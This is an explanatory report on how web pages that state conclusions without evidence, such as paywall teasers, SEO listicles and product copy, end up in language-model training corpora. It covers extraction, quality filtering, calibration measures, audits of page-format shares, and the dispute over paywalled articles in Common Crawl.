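# What language models learn from web text that states conclusions without evidence

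## What the text is and how a model learns from it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the public web, and then adapt it to answer questions. Some web pages support their claims with data or a named source, but many give only the conclusion. Training on these unsupported conclusions might contribute to two known faults of language models: overconfident answers and references that do not support the sentences that cite them. Whether it does is an empirical question, and testing it requires a few definitions.

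Take an invented example, in which three pages carry the claim that a walk after dinner lowers blood sugar.

- A newspaper site shows visitors without a subscription the headline "Evening walks lower blood sugar" and one further line, "The effect surprised even the doctors." Only subscribers can read on.
- A site that depends on search traffic offers "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner". Number four is "It lowers your blood sugar", and the two sentences below it repeat the point in the phrases people type into search engines.
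- A health magazine describes a trial. On some evenings 48 adults with type 2 diabetes walked for fifteen minutes after dinner, on others they sat, and two hours later their blood sugar was 8% lower after the walks. The writer adds that the trial lasted two weeks and that nobody without diabetes took part.

This report calls the newspaper's opening lines and the list *unsupported text*, meaning web text that states a conclusion and gives no data, reasoning or source for it on the page. The newspaper may support its conclusion carefully in the full article behind its paywall, but a program that collects only the opening lines gets the conclusion without the support.

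Several familiar kinds of page state conclusions without evidence. A *paywall teaser* is the headline and opening of an article whose remainder only subscribers can read. An *SEO page* (for search engine optimisation) is written mainly to rank high in search results. Product copy often qualifies, and so can a research abstract separated from its paper. *Clickbait* is a headline or post that withholds or exaggerates information to make the reader click. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) lists both among clickbait's standard tactics. Only the exaggerating kind belongs here, because a headline about what "this actress" did next withholds the conclusion itself.

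No large corpus has labels for whether claims are supported by evidence, so researchers have to use labels for page type. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats, several of which roughly correspond to unsupported text: "Truncated" for incomplete or paywalled pages, "Spam / Ads" for keyword stuffing among other things, "Listicle", "Product Page", and a category for organisations' descriptions of themselves, which are unverified and may be self-promotion. But "Truncated" also includes pages that mainly caption a video, an abstract counts as academic writing even though it leaves out most of the evidence, and a list of nine benefits could cite a trial for each.

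### Unsupported, false and badly written

Web text can be false, be badly written, or give no evidence for its claims. A text can have any one of these faults without the others, though people often confuse them. The newspaper's teaser is professionally written, and it is true if evening walks do lower blood sugar, but it gives no evidence. The magazine article gives its evidence and could still turn out to be wrong, since 48 people is a small sample. A forum post full of spelling mistakes can link to the trial and quote the right figure.

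Wikipedia is a useful test of the distinction because few people would call it junk. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) broke 1,485 biographies into single claims and had a language model judge the support for each. In an earlier pilot, the model's judgements had agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. About 20% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the body of the same article. Many were dates and places of birth or death that appeared nowhere else on the page, though such dates are usually right.

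The same researchers also checked sentences in the body that carried a citation, and about 27% of the claims there had no support in the cited sources that a reader can open. This is partly because many articles also rely on books and paywalled journalism, which the researchers could not check. The figure measures *citation support*, which is whether a cited source says what the sentence citing it claims. This differs from unsupported text because the page does name a source. It also differs from a *fabricated reference*, which is a citation to a work that does not exist.

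### From web page to model

The text is collected by a crawler, a program that downloads pages by following links. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs one called CCBot, and most open training corpora start from its public archive. According to Common Crawl's *About*, the organization publishes a crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month, and CCBot obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not download from a site. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample of the web that seldom includes all of any site.

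Extraction software then removes the HTML code that lays out the page, along with menus and other surrounding material, and keeps the main text.

Developers next filter the documents with fixed rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

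The last sorting step is a *quality filter*, a rule or classifier that selects crawled pages for training. Olmo 3's developers scored every remaining page with a small classifier, dropped low-scoring pages and included the best ones up to seven times in the training mix.

In *pretraining*, the model works through that mix and learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or word fragment. Olmo 3's mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on instructions, human preferences and graded tasks.

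The sequence is conventional. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), on a different model, gives extraction, cleaning, deduplication and model-based filtering in the same order.

Extraction can change how much support a page appears to have. Trafilatura, a widely used extractor, keeps tables by default but drops links, according to its documentation, *Core functions*. If the magazine writer had linked the words "a recent trial" to the trial, the extracted text would lose the address. Another extractor, jusText, generally removes tables, as Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) observed in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, so an article that kept its figures in a table would lose them. Some of the unsupported text in a corpus therefore had support on the original web page. Li and colleagues also ran three extractors ahead of the same set of filters and found that 61% of the surviving pages survived under only one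 extractor. The choice of extractor therefore affects which pages a model sees as well as what is left of them.

*MAPLE* (2026) points out that reducing a web page to plain text also removes its address, and with it the identity of the outlet. The same sentence from a medical journal and a supplement shop can then look identical in training.

The quality filter measures less than its name suggests. In Ostendorff (2026), *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, "quality" means a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark scores. Olmo 3's classifier learned to distinguish chat and question-answering text from ordinary web text. Neither definition covers whether a page gives grounds for what it states. A rule against very short documents may happen to remove the newspaper's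 teaser, but nothing obvious would remove a fluent list of nine benefits.

### Three senses of confidence

The word "confidence" refers to three different properties of a model's answer, and people often assume without argument that a claim about one also holds for another.

*Assertive wording* states a claim strongly, as in "Walking lowers blood sugar." "Walking may lower blood sugar" is less assertive because "may" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Researchers can score assertiveness from 0 to 1. On the scale in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), 0 is hesitant language, 1 is language that leaves no room for doubt, and "almost certain" ranks above "very good chance".

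*Stated confidence* is the certainty a model expresses about its own answer, as a number or in words, such as "I am 90% sure." A researcher usually has to ask for it.

*Token probability* is the probability a model assigns internally to a word or answer. For a multiple-choice question it is easy to read off. The model gives every possible next token a probability; the researcher takes those for the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to one:

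$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of the letter $k$ before rescaling. An answer in free text has no single token to look at. Researchers then multiply or average probabilities over the whole answer, or sample several answers and see how far they agree in meaning.

A model could write "Walking after dinner lowers blood sugar", reply "70%" when asked how sure it is, and give "yes" a token probability of 0.55 when asked whether the claim is true. Nothing in how the model works forces these three to match, and in measurements they often do not. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with token probabilities on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation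 was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation is low partly because models trained on instructions tend to give high ratings and have token probabilities near 1 on almost everything, which leaves little variation to compare.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions. Hedges are also an unreliable guide to a model's internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers* found that the same hedge accompanied quite different levels of internal confidence across datasets, often in line with how hard the dataset was.

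Human readers are also imprecise when they judge how confident a text sounds. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper bound for how sure a model seemed to be of its answer. The average English range was about 23 points wide. Japanese readers rated strongly worded answers as less confident than readers of the other languages did. Converting assertive wording into a single percentage therefore implies more precision than readers have.

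Web pages that state conclusions without evidence plainly contain assertive wording, but they rarely contain percentages and never contain token probabilities. An effect on a model's wording would therefore require the fewest extra assumptions. A change in the confidence a model states as a number, such as 90%, would also require an explanation of how assertive wording in the text affected that number.

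### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

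$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. All ten fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. If the model then gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and again gets six right, the new bin's accuracy equals its confidence, and the ECE over all twenty falls to ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

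*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a real case that looks worse. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, got 15.7% of its questions right. Its expected calibration error was 0.497 when confidence was measured by token probability and 0.783 when the model stated its confidence. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its stated confidence must have averaged about 94%.

ECE ignores direction, so it treats underconfident and overconfident answers alike. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time gets a perfect score of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. The method of obtaining confidence also matters. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated signal and stated numbers the worst, but other researchers have found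 stated numbers to be better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with how one measures, even when the answers stay the same.

ECE also measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether it has grounds for its answers. A model that had learned a thousand true health claims stated without evidence, and repeated them without hedging, could be very well calibrated on health questions. It might still be unable to distinguish claims based on large trials from claims based on small ones, and no calibration score would show this.

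### The causal chain

The suspicion that unsupported text makes models overconfident or careless with sources depends on four claims. The corpus must contain some quantity of this text. The model must learn something from it beyond the facts, such as a way of wording claims. What it learns must survive post-training and must show in the answers people get.

Different kinds of evidence test different links. Counts of page types in training corpora, and studies of what crawlers can reach, test whether the text is there. Theoretical work can show what a next-token predictor ought to learn from that text, and experiments that train models on altered text test whether a model does learn it. Most of these experiments use small models, so their results may not hold for larger ones. An *influence estimate*, a calculation of how much a given training document affected a given output, bears on both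 the learning and the answers. Comparisons of a base model with the assistant made from it test whether what the model learned survives post-training. The evidence on this link conflicts. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, one form of post-training, improved the calibration of stated confidence, while Zhang and colleagues found it worse in instruction-tuned models. Measurements of a finished assistant's confidence or citations test only the last link. They can establish that a model is overconfident, but not why. Besides web text, another plausible cause is the reward models used in post-training, which score answers in place of human judges and tend to favour confident ones.

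## Corpus audits: how much training text gives conclusions without support

The easiest part of the suspicion to check is whether training corpora contain much unsupported text. Several large corpora are public, and researchers have sorted their pages by format, depth of reasoning and completeness. These labels only indirectly show whether a page supports its conclusions, but they narrow the answer considerably. They also count against the common belief that paywall teasers make up a large part of training text.

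### Shares by page format

Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and had 200 billion left after removing noisy pages and duplicates. They then used a very large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, to assign one of the 24 formats to each page in a sample, based on its plain text and web address. Running that model on the whole corpus would have been extremely expensive, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce its choices and used it to label every page.

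They also measured how two popular quality filters change the mix of formats. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how a large model would rate a page's educational value. The DCLM-fastText filter uses short word sequences to score how closely a page resembles a reference set, mostly conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, the researchers kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus, and counted the formats again. The table shows the formats that matter most for unsupported text, as percentages of all tokens.

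| Page format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Listicles | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisational "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Truncated pages | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the six rows above | 22.8 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Content listings | 7.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
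| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

The top six rows are the formats where one would most expect conclusions without evidence, such as organisational news (press releases and company blogs). The six make up 22.8% of the tokens in the corpus, and half of that is product copy.

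Truncated pages are the smallest of the six categories, at 0.9%. The category includes login pages, video descriptions and image galleries as well as paywall teasers, so the teasers alone must make up less than 0.9%. The corpus contains nearly thirteen times as many tokens of product copy as of truncated text.

The 0.9% figure for truncated pages probably understates the share of teasers, because a page with several cut-off snippets, such as a newspaper's front page, counts as a content listing. Content listings hold 7.9% of the tokens, but they also include site maps, product catalogues and search results. Even if every listing contained only teasers, listings and truncated pages together would make up 8.8% of the tokens.

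Teasers are also short, so they make up a larger share of pages than of tokens. Let $t$ be the truncated share of tokens, $d$ the truncated share of pages, and $r$ the average length of a truncated page divided by the average length of any other page. Then

$$t = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + (1 - d)}$$

With a token share $t$ of 0.009 and truncated pages a fifth as long as the rest, the page share $d$ is 4.3%. If truncated pages are a tenth as long, it is 8.3%. Both lengths are illustrative assumptions. The token share is the better guide to how far teasers could affect a model's style of writing, because training adjusts the model for every token it predicts. The page share better reflects how many separate conclusions the model is trained on.

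Labelling errors matter more for a small category than for a large one. The large model assigned a format with at least 75% confidence on 79% of the test pages. On those pages, the small classifier's label matched 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of all other pages as "Truncated", those errors alone would produce a share of about 1%. The true share could easily be half or double the estimated 0.9%, but teasers are much less likely to be a major part of the corpus.

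The 22.8% is harder to interpret. It includes any pages in the six formats that do give evidence, such as product pages with measured specifications. It also leaves out unsupported conclusions in other formats, especially personal blogs, which hold 22.9% of the tokens. If half of all blog text were unsupported, it would add about 11 percentage points, as much as all the product pages in the corpus.

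Adding up formats therefore gives a very wide range. Counting only truncated pages and spam, which offer evidence least often, gives 3.1%. Counting all six formats plus every blog, comment section and user review gives 55.9%. Neither figure is a plausible estimate of unsupported text. Most of the gap comes from blogs and comments, and a reader would have to open those pages to see whether they give any support for their claims.

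### Labels for reasoning, completeness and marketing

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much text gives conclusions without support. It covers a much larger corpus of 23.6 billion pages and about 24 trillion tokens, drawn from 101 Common Crawl snapshots. A small language model labeled every page in each of twelve categories. One category is reasoning depth, and its lowest level, "No Reasoning", is for pages that contain facts but no evidence of reasoning about them. Another category records missing content. Its "Truncated Snippets" label covers trailing dots, unfinished paragraphs and cut-off text, while "Missing Referenced Data" covers pages that refer to a table that is no longer there, for example because the extractor dropped it.

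The "No Reasoning" label covers more than unsupported text. It should apply to pages that support none of their claims, but also to pages that present data without drawing a conclusion, such as a bus timetable or a table of blood sugar readings. If the labels are accurate, the share of "No Reasoning" pages is an upper limit on the share of wholly unsupported pages. It provides little information about pages that support only some of their claims. The labels are public, so anyone with enough storage can count them.

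The reliability of such a count depends on the label. Hojel and colleagues compared the small model's labels with those of two large models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On a random sample of pages, the small model scored 0.87 for reasoning depth but only 0.48 for missing content. A count of "Truncated Snippets" would therefore be much noisier than a count of "No Reasoning".

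People do not agree very well on these labels either. Six annotators labelled 1,150 pages for subject, page type, reasoning depth and education level. For any two people who labelled the same pages, the average kappa across the four labels was between 0.38 and 0.54. Each annotator agreed more closely with two large models than with the other annotators. Hojel and colleagues treat this as a reason to use models as the reference. If two careful readers often differ over how much reasoning a page contains, a figure such as "31.4% of pages contain no reasoning" would be too precise.

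*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) also labels pages for commercial bias, depth of reasoning, completeness and fifteen other properties. Its small models have annotated more than three billion documents, and the clearest figures in the paper are for German text. In FineWeb-2, a cleaned web crawl, 2.4% of documents received the top rating for writing quality and 0.6% received a high rating for educational value. In a collection of text from PDF files, the figures were 21.4% and 7.4%, and analytical reasoning was about twelve times as common. These ratings don't measure evidence directly, but they suggest that text which argues for its conclusions is much scarcer on ordinary web pages than in the reports and papers people publish as PDFs. Adding PDFs to the training mix therefore probably dilutes the unsupported text.

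The same labels can be used to check quality filtering. Nemotron-CC, a training corpus built from Common Crawl, sorts its pages into five quality tiers by combining the scores of several classifiers. Idahl and colleagues labelled 10,000 pages from each tier. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still contained pages of heavy or pure marketing, pages with very little information, and incomplete pages. The paper gives the shares of such pages only in a chart, so the exact amounts are unclear.

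Completeness is hard to judge from text alone. The instructions for the propella-1 labels list article excerpts as an example of a fragment and include the question of whether the content feels like a complete unit of information. The newspaper's teaser about evening walks ends with a finished sentence and doesn't show that eight hundred more words are behind a paywall. A model that sees only the extracted text could reasonably label it a complete, very short page. Every label of this kind probably misses some teasers that end with a finished sentence.

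All the propella-1 scores measure agreement with another model, Gemini 3 Pro. On 3,000 test documents, the largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 on a combined scale of that agreement. Idahl and colleagues point out that propella-1 and Gemini 3 Pro may share errors, since the propella-1 models were trained on labels from other frontier models.

Results from English text also may not hold for other languages. Idahl and colleagues compared six languages in FineWeb-2, all cleaned by the same pipeline, and found that commercial bias and information density varied most across languages, while reasoning and educational value varied less. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied Wettig and colleagues' formats to Romanian web text, but they report distributions only for topics and school levels, not for formats.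 More than 80% of the text was at primary or middle school level, and only about 1% required education beyond high school. School level is at best a loose hint about evidence, because text at any level can cite a trial or omit one.

A direct audit would take a random sample of crawled pages and look for the grounds of each claim, as Walden and colleagues did for Wikipedia biographies. A sample of 1,000 pages would be enough to estimate the share of wholly unsupported pages with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The difficult part is deciding which claims need support. For example, "Our family has baked bread here since 1962" gives no source, but few readers would want one.

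### Clickbait, search spam and machine-written pages

Human readers have counted clickbait in a sample of news headlines, though the sample was not drawn from a training corpus. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, sampled headlines published between 2000 and 2024 by 30 Croatian news outlets, both mainstream and fringe. Five volunteers judged each headline. Of 2,907 usable headlines, 1,536 (52.8%) were classed as clickbait, although the paper's abstract says "nearly half". The share stayed around 50% throughout the period, so the sample gives no sign that clickbait became more common as news moved to phones and social media.

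This figure does not measure unsupported text, for several reasons. The volunteers saw only the headlines, so they could label an accurate headline on a well-sourced article as clickbait because of its tone. Their agreement was moderate, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.53. The label also covers headlines that withhold their conclusion rather than state it without support. Still, the parts of speech suggest that clickbait headlines contain less that a reader could check. Proper nouns were about 1.5 times as frequent in the other headlines, and numbers 1.3 times, while clickbait had nearly twice as many pronouns.

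Headlines are also a tiny part of a corpus. News articles make up 9.0% of the tokens in the corpus of Wettig and colleagues. If half of them have clickbait headlines, and each headline adds ten words to a 500-word article, clickbait headlines make up roughly 0.09% of all tokens. The headline matters more on a teaser page, where it may be a third of the text.

Pages written for search engines are harder to count because they have no format of their own. The 2.2% of tokens under "Spam / Ads" includes keyword stuffing, in which a page crudely repeats search phrases with little other text. Competent SEO pages look like other kinds of pages. "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner" is a listicle, a buying guide full of sales links may pass as a personal blog, and a hotel's guide to local beaches may pass as a travel article. Pages written mainly to rank in search therefore probably hold more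 than 2.2% of the tokens, by an unknown margin. Counting spam in search results would not give the true share, because search results show pages that succeeded in ranking, while crawlers also collect pages that did not.

Machine-written pages pose a similar labeling problem. *Essential-Web v1.0* includes a "Machine-Generated" page type, but its examples are placeholder and garbled text. A fluent health article written by a chatbot would be labeled as whatever it resembles, most likely a blog post or a reference article.

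The 22.8% describes the web almost entirely as it was before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Wettig and colleagues took their pages from a public pool for research on data selection, which, according to Hojel and colleagues, consists of Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to late 2022. Chatbots have since made listicles and product descriptions nearly free to produce, so newer crawls may well contain more of both. The old shares may therefore not hold for developers who train on newer crawls.

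### What quality filters reward

Cleaning a web crawl removes most of its pages, but mostly for reasons other than quality. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion pages and kept 23.6 billion. Deduplication removed about 178 billion exact and near-duplicates, and the language filter removed about 36 billion more pages. The rules for document quality removed about 11 billion, a twentieth of all the pages removed.

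Those rules check surface features of a page. One rejects pages of fewer than 50 words, which would remove the eleven-word teaser about evening walks unless the page also included enough text from elsewhere on the site. Several others limit repetition. For example, a page fails if its most common two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters. The list of nine benefits could mention "blood sugar" in every paragraph and stay far below that limit.

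Learned filters have a much larger effect on the six formats where unsupported text seems most likely. The combined share of these formats falls from 22.8% to 12.0% under FineWeb-Edu and to 8.4% under DCLM-fastText. A token in one of them was about half as likely as an average token to pass the first filter, and a little over a third as likely to pass the second. Product pages account for most of the fall. The share of truncated pages, already small, drops to 0.6% under the first filter and 0.2% under the second.

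Filtering barely changes the share of listicles, which make up 3.1% of tokens before filtering, 2.8% after FineWeb-Edu and 3.1% after DCLM-fastText. The filters may well keep the better listicles and discard the worse ones, but token shares don't measure quality within the format. The filters don't penalize listicles as a whole the way they penalize product copy, perhaps because a list of benefits with a short explanation under each resembles teaching material.

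The two filters also differ in how they treat text in which individuals give their own views. Blogs, comment sections and user reviews together make up 33.1% of the unfiltered corpus. FineWeb-Edu cuts this share to 20.8%, while DCLM-fastText raises it to 39.6%. The increase comes from DCLM-fastText's reference set, which includes answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people explain difficult things in simple words. Pages written in that style score well, and they can be clear and friendly without naming a source. DCLM-fastText is very effective at removing unsupported marketing text, but because it also raises the share of blogs, comments and reviews, it could either raise or lower the overall share of unsupported text.

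FineWeb-Edu has a different weakness, which is that it may favor abstracts separated from their papers. It raises the share of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7% and of knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries, from 3.6% to 15.2%. Much of that text presumably supports its conclusions, but the academic writing also includes these abstracts. If they increase in proportion to academic writing overall, their share is 3.6 times what it was before filtering.

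Filtering for educational value could plausibly increase the proportion of health listicles, such as "9 Proven Benefits" pages, in a model's training text. In the unfiltered corpus, health text makes up 6.5% of the tokens and listicles 3.1%. Topic and format are close to independent there, so health listicles should make up about 0.2%, or 400 million tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter raises the share of health text to 14.3% and hardly changes that of listicles. If topic and format are still independent after filtering, health listicles would make up about 0.4%. This estimate is rough, and the filter may remove a larger share of health listicles than of other health pages, in which case the true figure is lower.

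Wettig and colleagues replaced each filter's selection with a random draw of pages that had the same mix of topics and formats. The random draw reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM-fastText's. FineWeb-Edu therefore works largely by favouring certain topics and formats, and a product page with excellent data is at a disadvantage because few product pages are educational. DCLM-fastText depends more on differences between pages with the same topic and format. Those differences could in principle include evidence, but none of the filter's training examples were labelled for it.

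Filters also reject a lot of text that other labels rate highly. Hojel and colleagues used their labels to assemble a medical collection of 235 million pages, all labelled as highly accurate and as containing at least basic reasoning. When they applied the DCLM-fastText filter at its usual threshold, it kept 81 million of those pages. The filter does favour such pages, since it kept 35% of them and its developers set the threshold to keep the top 10% of their own pool.

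That medical collection also excluded whole types of page, including news articles. It would have left out the magazine's report on the evening walks but could have included the abstract of the same trial as academic writing, even though the abstract gives less evidence. Selecting by type of publication is still a reasonable shortcut when nobody has labelled the evidence.

The effect of a filter can also depend on language. Negoiță and colleagues built a Romanian filter on the same five-point scale of educational value that FineWeb-Edu uses. Food and dining pages made up similar shares of the Romanian and English corpora before filtering, but filtering raised the share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The two filters were trained on different models' ratings of different pages, and the Romanian one apparently rated food pages as more educational than the English one did.

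Some older filters score a page by how predictable its wording is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Idahl and colleagues note that fluent nonsense does well on such a score. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that code samples from a service that deliberately plants errors passed a reproduction of a public filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code. Prose filters use other signals, so these rates may not apply to them. But a filter that scores style has no obvious way to distinguish a sentence about a real trial from an equally fluent sentence about one that never took place.

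## Paywalls and crawler access: which version of a page is collected

Many newspapers charge for their articles, yet truncated pages account for only 0.9% of the tokens in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled. One likely reason is that many paywalls don't stop a crawler. Some sites withhold the article on the server. Others send the whole article and hide it in the reader's browser, so a crawler can store the full text.

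### Two kinds of paywall

With a *server-side* paywall, the publisher's computer checks for a subscription before it sends the article. A visitor or crawler without one receives only the teaser.

With a *client-side* paywall, the server sends every visitor the full article and a script, a small program that runs in the browser. The script checks for a subscription and hides the text if it finds none, so a reader sometimes sees the complete article briefly before it disappears. A crawler that downloads the page without running the script keeps every paragraph, and extraction software can then process the page like a free article.

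Publishers have a reason to choose the less secure paywall design. *A Profile of Common Crawl*, from the technology blog Pixel Envy, points out that this design lets search engines read the full text, and that publishers could use a stricter paywall if they wanted one. A server can also send the full article to a search engine's crawler and only the teaser to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

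Scripts can also keep content from a crawler, because some pages arrive nearly empty and rely on a script to load the rest. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), a collection of 2,008 pages for testing extraction software, includes 23 such pages. Foley chose the pages for variety, so this 1.1% share is not an estimate for the whole web. The collection also includes product pages that keep content in a block of structured data outside the visible page, which many extractors skip. Those extractors lose any measurements in the block, just as they lose figures when they drop a table.

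Access can differ between two products from one company. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, reporters asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the full text of a nine-thousand-word article that *MIT Technology Review* reserves for subscribers. Both retrieved it, but the standard chat versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The reporters tested what a model can read while it answers a question, not what it reads in training.

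### The dispute over Common Crawl

On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who searched Common Crawl's archive and found full articles from publications that charge for access. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't log in to sites, but client-side paywalls don't stop it because it never runs the code that hides the text. In a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, Reisner estimates that the archive holds millions of articles from news organisations, including *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic*.

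That is a lot of journalism but a small part of a modern training corpus. Ten million articles of 800 words each would come to roughly 10 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of the 5.93 trillion in Olmo 3's training mix. The investigation therefore gives no reason to think that full paywalled articles dominate training text either, but it shows that a paywalled page is not necessarily truncated when it is collected.

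Reisner also checked whether Common Crawl had deleted articles at publishers' request. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that Common Crawl had removed about half of the members' content, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Reisner still found large quantities of it in the archive, and the files' modification dates gave no sign of changes to their content since 2016. Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained articles from the site. The tool gave the same kind of false result for more than 1,000 other domains.

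Common Crawl's executive director replied on the day of publication. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied that the organisation lies to publishers and wrote that its crawler does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. Skrenta explained that Common Crawl cannot delete pages from its archive because editing the files would break them. It instead leaves the pages' addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools.

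The two accounts of the paywalls are more compatible than their tone suggests. A crawler that downloads a public address and ignores the paywall script does not log in, but it still collects an article the publisher meant to sell. Skrenta's explanation of deletion supports Reisner's central finding that old articles remain in the files. A developer who trains on older crawls can therefore still use articles whose publishers have since opted out.

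The News/Media Alliance, a trade body, sent Common Crawl a letter on 29 April 2026 demanding that it remove articles on request and prohibit the use of its archive for AI (*News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter that explicitly covered paywalled and subscriber-only content. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter, Tobitt reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). The demands are good evidence of what publishers object to, but they don't measure how much of each site the archive holds in full.

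AI companies may also get full articles from sources other than Common Crawl. *The New York Times* and three other newspapers have sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, alleging that it bypasses paywalls and sells scraped articles to AI firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). In a test by the *Times*, Brave's service for software developers returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words of one story (Rijo, 2026, *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*). A single story chosen by a plaintiff can't show how often this happens, and a firm that buys such text may use it to answer questions without training on it.

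### Paywalled sites in three older corpora

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora built from Common Crawl. Trained annotators found that 24.6% of the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens had a paywall or a limit on use, compared with 1.6% of a random sample. News sites probably account for most of this difference, since they make up half of the largest domains but only 5.3% of the random ones.

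The researchers combined the two samples and estimated that domains with paywalls supply 4.1% of the tokens in C4, 4.9% in RefinedWeb and 10.8% in Dolma. Because the annotators labelled domains rather than pages, these figures include all the text from a newspaper with a paywall, even free articles and articles that the crawler captured in full. They therefore don't measure the share of text that comes from teasers. Some sites in C4 may also have introduced their paywalls after the April 2019 crawl but before the annotators visited them.

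The domain shares still set rough upper limits on how much text could come from these sites' teasers. Suppose, using invented page lengths, that half the pages on paywalled domains are 50-word teasers and the other half are 800-word articles. Teasers then make up about 6% of those domains' tokens, or 0.6% of Dolma and 0.2% of C4. If nine pages in ten are teasers, teasers' shares of the two corpora rise to 3.9% and 1.5%. Teasers would have to outnumber full articles by a very wide margin to make up much of either corpus.

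### Which sites keep crawlers out

A publisher can also use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect any of its pages. If a crawler complies, neither the article nor the teaser enters the corpus. Blocking therefore affects the mix of sites more than the length of individual pages.

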